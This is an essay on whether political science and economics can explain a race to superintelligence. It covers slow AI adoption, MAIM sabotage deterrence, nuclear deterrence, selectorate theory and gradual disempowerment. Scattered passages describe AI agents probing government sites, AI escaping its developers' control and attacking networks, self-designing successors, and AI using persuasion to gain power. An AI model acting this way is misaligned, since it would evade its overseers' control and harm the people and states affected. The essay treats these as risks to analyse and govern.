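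Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from capability to social effect into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people adopt the products, and organisations and laws adapt to them. This last stage is the slowest part of diffusion. A hospital might buy a diagnostic system in a month, then spend years deciding who signs the diagnosis and who pays when it is wrong. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) reports that almost a year after ChatGPT got "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day.

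They also observe that AI often speeds up the parts of a job that weren't holding it back. Let *s* be the share of the total time that goes into the part AI can do, and let AI do that part *k* times faster. The whole job then takes

(1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*

of its former time. If *s* is 0.4 and *k* is 10, the job takes 0.64 of the time it used to. Even infinitely fast AI would only bring this down to 0.6, since somebody still has to hold the meetings and get the permits.

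Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect AI that improves itself to become superintelligent, because many of the limits on its power lie outside the system, in institutions and the physical world, and a better design doesn't remove them. Narayanan told O'Reilly that self-improvement would follow the usual patterns. In a footnote in the guide, however, he and Kapoor admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if self-improvement succeeds.

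Critics have mostly attacked the word "normal". An interviewer for Persuasion (2026) objected that something on the scale of electricity seems pretty abnormal even if it takes decades. *AI is not normal technology* argues that gradual effects don't imply that AI is continuous with past technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never meant to sort technologies into normal and abnormal ones, which is a fair answer to both objections. They say "AI as Technology" would have been a better title, but that nobody would have noticed what they were arguing against.

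The education writer Audrey Watters objects from the opposite direction. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, Watters (2026) argues that calling AI normal is another story of inevitable progress, in which people may adjust to a technology but never refuse it. Her criticism is partly mistaken, because Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that technology determines its own future. But she is right that adoption rates reflect who has the power to refuse. A warehouse worker whose employer installs a monitoring system has less of that power than a school district that can turn down an AI tutor.

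*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* raises the harder question of what work AI would leave for people. When machines replaced physical labor, people moved to mental work. On the paper's reading of Narayanan, AI would also take over most of the decisions of a chief executive such as Apple's Tim Cook, and it is unclear what mental work would remain. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend more and more of their working time controlling AI. That forecast is reasonable as long as people can tell whether the AI's decisions are good. They might not be able to do this with a superintelligence, and their formal authority would then give them little real control.

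### Collective minds and the politics of the word

Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, thinks superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. In a talk described in the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he said that corporations, democracies and religions are superintelligent because they have abilities that people don't have on their own. His example was Kaizen, a Japanese system of factory management in which workers became better at improving their own step when they got carefully chosen information about the whole production process. Weyl thinks digital systems become dangerous when engineers separate them from people, because the systems then lose the feedback that keeps them stable.

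If Weyl is right to call corporations superintelligent, political scientists have been studying superintelligence all along. That is a good reason to study teams of people and machines with the existing tools, but not to assume that a machine with no people in it would act like a company. The comparison fails at an important point because people do a corporation's thinking. They want wages and promotions, they misunderstand each other, and they sometimes leak documents or refuse orders. Much of what political scientists know about organisations concerns how leaders cope with this. A million copies of one program might have none of these habits, or might have different ones.

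In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay for the magazine Noema, digital humanities lecturer James O'Sullivan argues that predictions of superintelligence are a strategy for power. He says the heads of AI companies warn of a catastrophe and present themselves as the only people responsible enough to prevent it, which helps them attract enormous investment, avoid regulation and keep decisions in a few hands. Meanwhile, governments pay less attention to people whom AI already harms, such as warehouse workers whose handheld devices time their bathroom breaks. He also notes that researchers have been promising human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since the mid-twentieth century, a timeline that justifies spending now while delaying any accountability for the prediction.

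O'Sullivan's best evidence comes from OpenAI, whose board tried to fire Sam Altman in November 2023 because it doubted his candour. Employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in the company but had no formal control over its board, offered to hire them. Altman returned and the board members resigned. O'Sullivan concludes that OpenAI put profit ahead of its mission to protect humanity as soon as the two conflicted.

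Other writers share some of his suspicion. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, distrusts AGI because it attracts so much excitement, and Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, thinks fears of malicious superintelligence have overshadowed AI's political and economic risks. Politicians have since started using the word "superintelligence". Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, describes Donald Trump telling the United Nations that frontier AI should be called "super intelligence", and that whoever wins it wins.

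Asking who gains from a belief is ordinary political analysis. It explains a good deal about how AI companies behave, but it doesn't show that the belief is false. Arms manufacturers profit from warnings of war, for example, but those warnings can still be right. Warnings also don't always get the companies what O'Sullivan says they want. In late 2026 Meta's chief AI officer, Alexander Wang, wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that humanity might lose control of it. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari responded by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. O'Sullivan writes that his proposals, which include giving citizens' assemblies real authority over AI, don't depend on whether superintelligence arrives.

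### Fast capabilities, slow adoption

Test results from 2026 count against the expectation that AI would stall. In March the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games that come without instructions. People can solve all of them. The foundation reported that the best AI score was 0.5% at release, and that Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July and GPT-6 Astra 63% in September. Astra got 99.9% when it ran with memory-management features that OpenAI had designed. Farrell and Shalizi think statistical models cope badly with anything genuinely novel, and these results count against a strong version of that view. They are weaker evidence against the example of the benefits officer, because a game has a score and a definite way to win, which a strange benefits claim lacks, and because developers had six months to prepare for games of this type.

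AI systems can also complete longer tasks than before. METR estimates the length of task that a system completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives an estimate of about three and a half hours for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. By May 2026, METR's estimate for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was 16 hours or more. METR considers its tests unreliable beyond 16 hours, and a correction in March lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%, so the exact rate of growth is uncertain.

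Firms have moved much more slowly. The share of US businesses using AI rose from 18% to 22% over eight months, according to a Census Bureau survey discussed in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). Large companies are keener to use AI. In *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

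Software is a good place to look for the missing gains because programmers adopted AI early and need few permits. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. The bottleneck formula fits these numbers if coding makes up about 36% of the work behind a release (*s* = 0.36), since making coding 2.8 times as fast (*k* = 2.8) would then make the whole job about 1.3 times as fast. This is only a rough check because 180% was the top of the range. In a June 2026 essay that Willison quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the evidence from software is enough to reject the idea that AI will cause mass layoffs once it passes some capability threshold.

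Narayanan and Kapoor's scepticism that AI can do AI research also has some support. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Narayanan and Kapoor published an essay in August 2026 titled *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*.

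Their prediction about persuasion has held up less well. In 2025 they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Giving to charity isn't obviously against a donor's interests, so the prediction may still be right. The result still matters because many of the outside limits on AI depend on people's ability to refuse something. A system that is very good at changing those people's minds can turn capability into power without waiting for institutions to reform.

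Capabilities grew quickly while their economic effects lagged, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. They say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their thesis. This means that benchmark scores can't refute the thesis, but also that low adoption figures are poor evidence about how capable AI will become, since companies can be slow to use a technology that is improving very fast.

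### If superintelligence did arrive

Slow adoption is a good reason to expect existing social science to keep explaining AI for some years. It doesn't show that the same theories would cover a superintelligence, and neither pair of authors claims that it does. Narayanan and Kapoor say "we do not know" what comes after the world they describe. Farrell and Shalizi accept that the institutions they study might one day become irrelevant, though they regard this as a pious hope, not a rational forecast.

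Adoption is slow because it depends on people at every stage. Managers hesitate, professional bodies write rules, and courts decide who is liable. Expecting superintelligence to follow the same pattern assumes that these people could still delay it. Average adoption across firms may also be the wrong measure of political impact. The atomic bomb changed relations between states within a few years because a handful of governments had it, even though no private company ever adopted it. If one army or ruler used a superintelligence, the balance of power could shift while most businesses were still deciding whether to adopt it.

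Some of the social science would probably apply to a superintelligence. It would be smaller than the world it had to model, so it would have to simplify and leave things out. It would also face conflicts between goals that no calculation can settle. But Simon explained institutions as a remedy for the limits of human minds. His theory implies different institutions for minds with much looser limits, and the history of human ministries is a poor guide to what those institutions would be.

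## Do states stay in charge, and can deterrence work, in a race to superintelligence?

Existing theories of arms races and deterrence are more likely to work when governments and companies compete over AI than when AI systems rule. They could still fail if superintelligence changed what governments can do to each other, or if companies rather than governments decided how the race ended.

The best-known argument for racing comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. His 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* argued that superintelligence would bring such a large military advantage that it was a matter of national security, and that the United States had to build it before China did. He called his position "AGI realism". He expected the US government to take charge of the work by 2027 or 2028, partly because he thought private companies couldn't protect it from foreign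 spies. Dario Amodei has similarly argued that a temporary lead could become a lasting one.

Chinese officials can reason the same way. If the winner of the race will dominate everyone else, China has as much reason to stop an American project as the United States has to finish it.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, turn this problem into a proposal for keeping the peace. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which a nuclear attack by either superpower would have destroyed both. It rests on four claims:

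1. A state that alone had superintelligence could build weapons that no rival could resist, or it could lose control of the system and endanger everyone.
2. Rival states would take great risks to avoid either outcome.
3. They could sabotage the project, because advanced AI depends on enormous data centres and a fragile supply of chips.
4. Each state can foresee the sabotage, so none makes a bid for dominance.

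Hendrycks and his co-authors describe an escalation ladder in which rivals start with covert sabotage and move on to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. A state that suffers the milder attacks has a chance to back down before the worse ones. They most want to deter an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do AI research without human researchers and so design their own successors. They also oppose an American crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, because rivals would treat it as a bid for dominance.

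Under MAIM, a government threatens to strike before its rival finishes building superintelligence, rather than to strike back after an attack, as in a nuclear standoff. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

### Why strike before a rival finishes?

Suppose the United States is a few months from superintelligence, and its president promises to use the system only for peaceful purposes and to share the wealth. China's leaders might much prefer that offer to a war, if they could rely on it. But once the United States has a decisive strategic advantage, no alliance or trade embargo can make it keep its word, and even a sincere president has no way to bind the next one. In the bargaining model of war, this is a commitment problem, one of the main reasons rational states fight when a deal would leave both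 better off. China would have to choose between striking while it still could and depending on American goodwill from then on.

A government could start a war to prevent an AI breakthrough that was never going to happen. Karl Mueller, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), argues that what leaders believe about AI matters more for stability than how fast it is actually improving. He cites Japan in 1941 as a desperate state that launched a disastrous war because the alternative looked worse.

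Mueller also thinks that China might not want to strike. Its leaders could let American companies do the expensive pioneering work, copy or steal the results, and try to put them to better use. A country with that plan would spy on American data centres rather than attack them. Countries with weaker AI programmes have fewer options. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia might prefer outright war if it lost hope of both disrupting its rivals' projects and stealing their best models.

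The promise might be easier to believe if the AI would refuse to help its owner subdue other countries and foreign inspectors could confirm this. Developers can't yet guarantee such behaviour, and the leading country would have to accept the restriction while it was still ahead.

### What nuclear deterrence relies on

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who work on AI policy, argue that nuclear deterrence works because seven conditions hold. A nuclear launch is an unmistakable act of war, the victim can see the missiles coming, and it knows who fired them. The victim's own weapons will probably survive the attack and reach their targets. The weapons don't launch themselves, and both sides understand all of this. They think AI deterrence fails four of these conditions and may fail the other three.

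**Visible capability.** Satellites can photograph a data centre, but they can't show what its computers are working on. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Jason Ross Arnold warns that a state might miss an advance that lets its rival achieve dominance, or might mistake normal activity for a threat and sabotage it.

Some invented numbers show how common needless sabotage could be. Suppose that in any given month there is a 2% chance that the rival is running an intelligence recursion. Spies detect a real one 90% of the time, but they also raise a false alarm in 5% of the months when nothing is going on. When an alarm sounds, the chance that it is real is

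(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.27.

Almost three out of four alarms would be false, even though the spies are good at their job.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also expect the threat of sabotage to push rivals into accepting inspections. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, considers this circular. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), he points out that a state can't punish its rival for crossing a line that it needs the inspections to see. To force inspections, it would have to threaten something it can already see, such as ordinary data centres or targets unrelated to AI, and the rival would have good reason to resist that as blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that poor visibility isn't a problem only for MAIM, but it weakens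 a strategy that depends on attacking at the right moment more than it weakens a defensive one.

Deterrence is harder without clear red lines, and AI research becomes automated gradually, unlike a missile launch, which happens at a definite moment. If a laboratory's AI systems did 30% of the research in spring, 45% in summer and 60% in autumn, a rival would find it hard to explain why any one of these steps justified an attack, and by the time the share reached 100% it might be too late. Strategists call this *salami slicing*, because an opponent who takes one thin slice at a time never gives you a good reason to fight.

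Hendrycks answers that thousands of AI systems doing fully automated research would be a recognisable line, and that those systems would probably need months to produce a superintelligence. Abecassis thinks it might take much less time, and that waiting for full automation leaves almost no margin for error. He would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Inspectors could check those more easily, but the earlier line would delay the benefits of advanced AI for everyone.

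Hendrycks and Khoja add that deterrence can work without an exact line. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. The comparison is only partly helpful, because a hacker who switches off a city's electricity knows that he is doing something hostile, while a programmer who improves a research tool may not realize that she has provoked a foreign government.

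Nuclear submarines deter attacks because an attacker can't find them all, so some would survive to retaliate. Sabotaging a rival's AI might fail, and it might also provoke retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might decide to risk American domination rather than nuclear war, and the United States would then have little reason to take their threats of sabotage seriously.

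Hendrycks and Khoja say that this judges MAIM by the wrong standard, because sabotage works by stopping a project, whether or not anyone can retaliate or the victim even knows who did it. Anonymity would make small attacks easier to threaten. Mueller thinks attacks below some level of severity would carry little risk of nuclear war, though nobody can be sure in advance where that level is. He adds that an attack small enough to hide may do too little damage to matter.

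The proposal also requires governments to leave their AI projects exposed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states not to protect their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. During the Cold War, each superpower could protect its missiles while leaving its cities exposed. Under MAIM, a government must expose the project it hopes will make it powerful, which it will find much harder to accept.

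The RAND Corporation, a research institute that did much of the early work on nuclear strategy, has published contrary advice. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough that an attack on it would achieve little. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurances, as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Resilience makes a first strike less tempting, but it also makes it safer for a state to seek dominance, so states also need some other reason for restraint.

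**Control of one's own weapons.** Unlike a nuclear warhead, which stays in its silo until someone launches it, an advanced AI system might escape its owner's control. Wildeford and Delaney see this as one way AI deterrence could end in catastrophe. Hendrycks and Khoja see it as a reason for even a country's allies to oppose its AI project. Both could be right, since a danger to everyone gives governments a common interest in stopping but doesn't help them verify that the others have stopped.

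### Would the threat be strong enough?

Even a credible threat of sabotage might fail to deter a state. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argued that a state loses about as much by halting its project as by having it sabotaged, since the project ends either way. The state might therefore continue and hope to avoid sabotage.

A simple model makes the objection more exact. Let *V* be the value of completing the project, *s* the chance that it survives sabotage, *C* the cost of trying, and *K* any further punishment if it fails. A government that compares only expected gains and losses goes ahead when

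*sV* > *C* + (1 − *s*)*K*.

Suppose that *V* is 100 and *C* is 5. If rivals threaten only the project itself, *K* is zero, and the attempt is worthwhile whenever its chance of survival is above 5%, so sabotage would have to work almost every time to deter it. If rivals also threaten to destroy power stations and ports, raising *K* to 30, the attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of survival is above about 27%.

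The evidence suggests that sabotage wouldn't work reliably. Abecassis cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium-enrichment centrifuges. It was one of the most successful cyberattacks on machinery, yet it probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges within its reach. In the war games he has seen, American and Chinese teams routinely sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects but never stopped them. Few such games have taken place, and the players were guessing about the technology. Still, he has good grounds for concluding that MAIM would probably have to rely on wider punishment, which is more likely to lead to war.

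Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM would be worthwhile even if a determined rival pressed on. The rival would have to divert money from research to protection, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They hope that deterrence will hold for some years, until states can agree on inspections. This is a more modest claim than the comparison with nuclear deterrence suggests, because slowing the race would not end it.

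The disagreement is mostly about the numbers to put into the theory. Both sides agree that threats work by changing an opponent's expected gains and losses, and deterrence theory shows them which facts they need. But they have to guess the value of winning and the chance that sabotage succeeds, and they have no earlier case to check their guesses against.

### Does superintelligence bring military dominance?

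MAIM and AGI realism share the premise that a large enough lead in AI would let one country dominate the rest. Critics of AGI realism reject this premise, pointing out that most wars are limited wars, in which a country uses only part of its strength and its political will matters as much as its weapons. The United States was far richer and better armed than the Taliban, but it left Afghanistan in 2021 and the Taliban returned to power, so superior technology doesn't guarantee success. The example is weaker evidence about a superintelligence that could win a war with little spending and few deaths, because the American public lost patience with the war in Afghanistan partly over the money spent and the lives lost.

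The political scientist James Fearon makes a stronger argument in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues. Until nuclear weapons existed, a country had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. Now North Korea, with a tiny economy and about 7% as many people as the United States, can deter a superpower from invading. Fearon compares conflict before the bomb to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which the bids are risks of nuclear war, so a weaker country can prevail if it cares more about the outcome.

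To escape this situation, a country with superintelligence would need either a first strike that destroyed all of its enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence. Suppose the enemy has 200 weapons, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13.

Raising the 99% to 99.9% would still leave about an 18% chance that at least one weapon survived. The attacker would also have trouble estimating its chances, because it couldn't rehearse the operation under real conditions. Meanwhile, the enemy could build decoys, move its launchers at random or hide more submarines.

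The calculation assumes that the weapons fail independently, but a cyberattack on the system that controls them might disable them all at once. Fearon answers that governments already isolate much of this equipment from outside networks and could isolate it more thoroughly. The effects of a cyberattack on communications would also wear off, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before then. An enemy could get around missile defence by smuggling small nuclear devices into the country, as criminals do with drugs.

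Fearon allows one large exception, an AI that could control the minds of leaders or of the officers in charge of nuclear weapons. He sees no defence against this, though he regards the ability as fanciful. Experiments in which AI persuades people to donate to charity are a long way from it. He also says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security on their own initiative. His argument is therefore about states that use superintelligence against each other, and it gives little reason to think deterrence would work against an AI with nothing that a nuclear missile could threaten.

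Within those limits, the argument is persuasive, at least about invasion. But a nuclear threat is credible only when something vital is at stake. A country with superintelligence might take over its rivals' export markets, win away their allies and occupy the useful parts of space without giving anyone reason enough to start a nuclear war. It could become far more powerful than its rivals even while their deterrents still worked.

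If Fearon is right, states have much less reason to race or to sabotage each other. He thinks governments should worry more about small groups using AI to make biological weapons, a danger that both the United States and China would like to prevent. Governments may not take his advice. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a government can't base its security on the hope that AI companies are wrong about what they are building. A president who hears that nuclear deterrence will probably survive may worry more about the chance that it won't.

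### Companies or governments?

Much writing about AI safety focuses on companies. Researchers join the company they consider most responsible, hoping that it will win the race or that they will have influence when it matters. But even if that company built a safe superintelligence, another company might build a dangerous one a month later. The winner would therefore need to perform a *pivotal act*, a single action that stops all its rivals. Yudkowsky has used the example of an AI that destroys all the world's advanced AI chips, though he doesn't offer it as a plan.

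*AI Researchers Don't Understand the State* objects that this view treats governments as passive. To stop everyone else from building AI, a company would have to gain control of all the world's governments, and there is no reason to expect them to allow it.

The objection is right about what governments would want, but it doesn't show that they could achieve it. A company depends on its government until it has a superintelligence it can use. Its staff live under that government's laws, its data centres need electricity from a public grid, and police can enter its offices. Once the company has a decisive strategic advantage, the police may no longer be able to stop it. The outcome would depend on whether officials understood what the company was doing in time to intervene. A company might also act with its own government's support, in which case foreign governments would face the same choice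 about sabotage as before.

In less extreme circumstances, public and private power are hard to separate. Srivastava and Bullock (2024), in *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, expect states and technology companies to cooperate and compete at the same time, because states want control over AI systems but also need them to govern. They reject the idea that companies are replacing states. Countries such as India want their own "sovereign AI", but those that buy the chips for it from Nvidia, an American company, become dependent on a foreign supplier.

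Threatening a government deters a company only if the government can control that company. Mueller notes that Chinese leaders might doubt Washington's ability to control an AGI that an American company had developed. They might then decide that threatening the president is pointless and attack the company's data centres instead. In the same volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that ordinary arms control works badly for AI because military and civilian systems look alike, and inspections thorough enough to tell them apart would reveal too many secrets. They suggest a cartel of leading states and companies that would require military AI to carry recognisable marks or run on distinct hardware. Companies would join to keep their access to profitable markets.

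### Who made the decisions in 2026?

AI companies themselves made several of the year's most important safety decisions. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (September 2026) reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. A few days later, Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* said that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. OpenAI based both decisions on its own judgement of its systems and could reverse them.

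Competition limits how long such restraint can last. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that in February Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. By September, OpenAI was asking for regulation, according to Reuters's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). A company that stops its own work can't be sure that its rivals will stop too, so political scientists would expect it to turn to a government for that assurance.

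The US government asked AI companies for much less than it could have. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an agreement on internal controls and outside auditors, which the Associated Press described in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The agreement is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. This is probably because Trump didn't want to regulate the companies, rather than because they are now too powerful to regulate, since he has repeatedly said that he won't slow the industry down. An administration that can get the heads of the leading AI companies to sign an accord could also ask Congress for a law, and the accord doesn't show whether the companies could defeat one.

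Governments were more clearly in charge of diplomacy. American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks in September, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. Trump and Xi Jinping then met at the White House and agreed to hold a regular dialogue (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026) and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Private companies had largely built the technology these agreements cover, so how much the officials have to tell each other will depend on the companies' cooperation.

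On 10 November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said a meeting in Shenzhen later that month would take the dialogue further. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", but said the countries would keep competing. In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

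A warning channel could make false alarms less dangerous. If an AI system escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese networks, for example, an early call might persuade Chinese leaders that the attack wasn't an act of war. The commitment problem is harder to solve because it doesn't come from a misunderstanding. Chinese leaders could know exactly how close an American company was to superintelligence and still have no reason to trust the United States with it.

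## What happens to political institutions if rulers no longer need people?

A government that wins the race to superintelligence, or buys its AI from the winner, still has its own population to rule. Every ruler so far has depended on soldiers, officials and taxpayers. If AI replaced them, rulers would have less to fear from their subjects and less reason to look after them.

A ruler who no longer needed people would still be a human who wants to stay in power, so theories of why rulers behave as they do have a fair chance of applying to him.

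### How many supporters does a ruler need?

*Selectorate theory* explains how rulers treat their people by the number of supporters the rulers need. *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) defines the *selectorate* as everyone with some chance of becoming one of the ruler's essential supporters. The *winning coalition* is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler must keep to stay in power. When Richard I of England died in 1199, the selectorate for the next king consisted of 197 barons and the pope. In Saddam Hussein's Iraq, every adult could vote, but Hussein's rule depended on the Republican Guard and his kinsmen.

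Rulers can reward their supporters with private goods that only those supporters receive, such as bribes, contracts and protection from the law, or with public goods that benefit everyone, such as clean water and honest courts.

Suppose a country has two million adults, and its ruler has $100 million to spend. If she needs the support of a million voters, the money comes to $100 each. If she needs only a thousand officers and businessmen, it comes to $100,000 each. She could instead spend the money on clinics that are worth $300 a year to every adult. With a coalition of a million she should build the clinics, because $300 is more than $100. With a coalition of a thousand she should hand out the cash. If *B* is the budget, *W* the size of the coalition and *v* the value of the clinics to each person, the clinics are the better way to keep her supporters when

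*v* > *B*/*W*.

With these numbers, the clinics become the better choice once the coalition is larger than about 333,000. Real governments provide a mixture of private and public goods, but the share of public goods should likewise grow with the coalition. The ruler's kindness makes little difference, because a dictator who built the clinics out of sympathy for the poor would give his thousand supporters a good reason to back a rival who offered them the cash.

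Small coalitions are also more loyal. A rival needs some of the ruler's supporters to help him take over, but he can't credibly promise to keep them in his coalition afterwards. If *S* is the size of the selectorate, a defector's chance of a permanent place in the new coalition is about *W*/*S*. In the example, that is one in two for the million voters and one in 2,000 for the thousand officers and businessmen. An officer who defects gives up $100,000 a year for an expected $50 a year under the new ruler, so he will tolerate a lot of bad government before defecting. Consistent with this, *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2008) reports that democratic leaders stay in office only about half as long as autocrats on average.

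King Leopold II of Belgium relied on very different coalitions in the two countries he ruled. In the Congo he depended on a small armed force, the Force Publique, which helped him plunder the country. In Belgium he was a constitutional monarch with an elected parliament, and during his reign more people gained the vote and new laws limited child labour. He was the same man in both places, so his character can't explain the difference. Racism and distance probably explain part of it.

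A comparison within one country avoids some of these complications. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's *Tanzania's Economic and Political Performance*, districts where the president needed fewer supporters got more maize vouchers and road construction, while those where he needed more got better access to health care and more household electricity.

The cross-country evidence is less secure. Critics argued that the theory's founders had not properly separated the effect of coalition size from the other effects of democracy. The founders accepted part of this criticism but maintain that coalition size still predicts what governments provide.

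### Replacing soldiers, officials and taxpayers

AI could reduce the number of supporters a ruler needs, and it could also change where the ruler's money comes from. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model includes both. In simplified form, the money that a ruler can use as she likes is

*D* = *R* + *T* − *G* − *Wz*,

where *T* is tax on the work of citizens, *G* is spending on public goods, and *z* is the payment to each member of the coalition. *R* is income that needs little work from citizens, such as oil revenue or foreign aid.

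Even a selfish ruler may want to spend money on *G*, because healthy and educated people produce more and pay more tax. Suppose a school system costs $50 million a year and adds $60 million to tax revenue. A dictator who doesn't care about children should still build the schools, because he makes $10 million a year from them. If AI does most of the country's work and educated workers add only $5 million to tax revenue, the same schools lose him $45 million a year, and he has a reason to close them.

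Some public goods also help people to rebel. Farmers can learn from a free press what their crops are worth, but also that other farmers are angry. A ruler who depends on taxes has to weigh the danger of revolt against the production he would lose by closing the newspapers, while one who depends on oil can close them and lose little revenue. In statistical tests, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that governments facing revolutionary pressure cut public goods and were more likely to become more authoritarian if they had a lot of oil revenue or aid, while those without it provided more public goods and became more democratic.

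In selectorate theory, income from AI would probably act like oil revenue, but automated police would change the result. If machines could put down any revolt, a ruler would have less reason to censor newspapers, because angry readers couldn't overthrow the government. Such a dictatorship might be strict or indifferent, so the theory doesn't imply that every ruler with automated police would run a totalitarian state.

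Needing fewer people may also make a ruler less secure. Suppose machines replace the army and the civil service, and the ruler needs only the ten engineers who maintain them. She can pay each engineer $10 million out of the original budget. But if only 20 people in the country have the necessary skills, *W*/*S* is one in two, as it was for the million voters. The engineers can change sides without much fear of losing their place, so their loyalty is weak, and they may be more dangerous to her than her generals were. She therefore has a reason to train thousands of possible replacements, or to let the AI maintain itself.

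If the AI maintains itself and reliably obeys her, *W* falls towards zero. The model then can't predict how she will treat people, because how she spends the money doesn't affect whether she stays in power. She could close every hospital or build excellent ones. Her choice would depend almost entirely on her character, which made little difference for the dictator with a thousand supporters. If the AI could refuse to obey her, it would be the supporter she has to satisfy.

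### Gradual disempowerment

The ruler in these examples acts deliberately. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose their influence even if nobody planned it and every AI system did what its operator asked.

Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well, for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human work and thought. The researchers think that this dependence may matter more, and that people underestimate it because they have never seen a society without it.

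They use coffee to explain how this works in an economy. A customer can buy a cup because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn money, and the customer has money because somebody pays for his work too. Workers have received about 60% of American national income for over a century. If AI took over the work, most of that money would go elsewhere, and companies would have less reason to produce what ordinary people want. People might still live well on investments or government payments while their share of total spending shrank. In a worse case, AI businesses could outbid them for land and energy, making even necessities too expensive.

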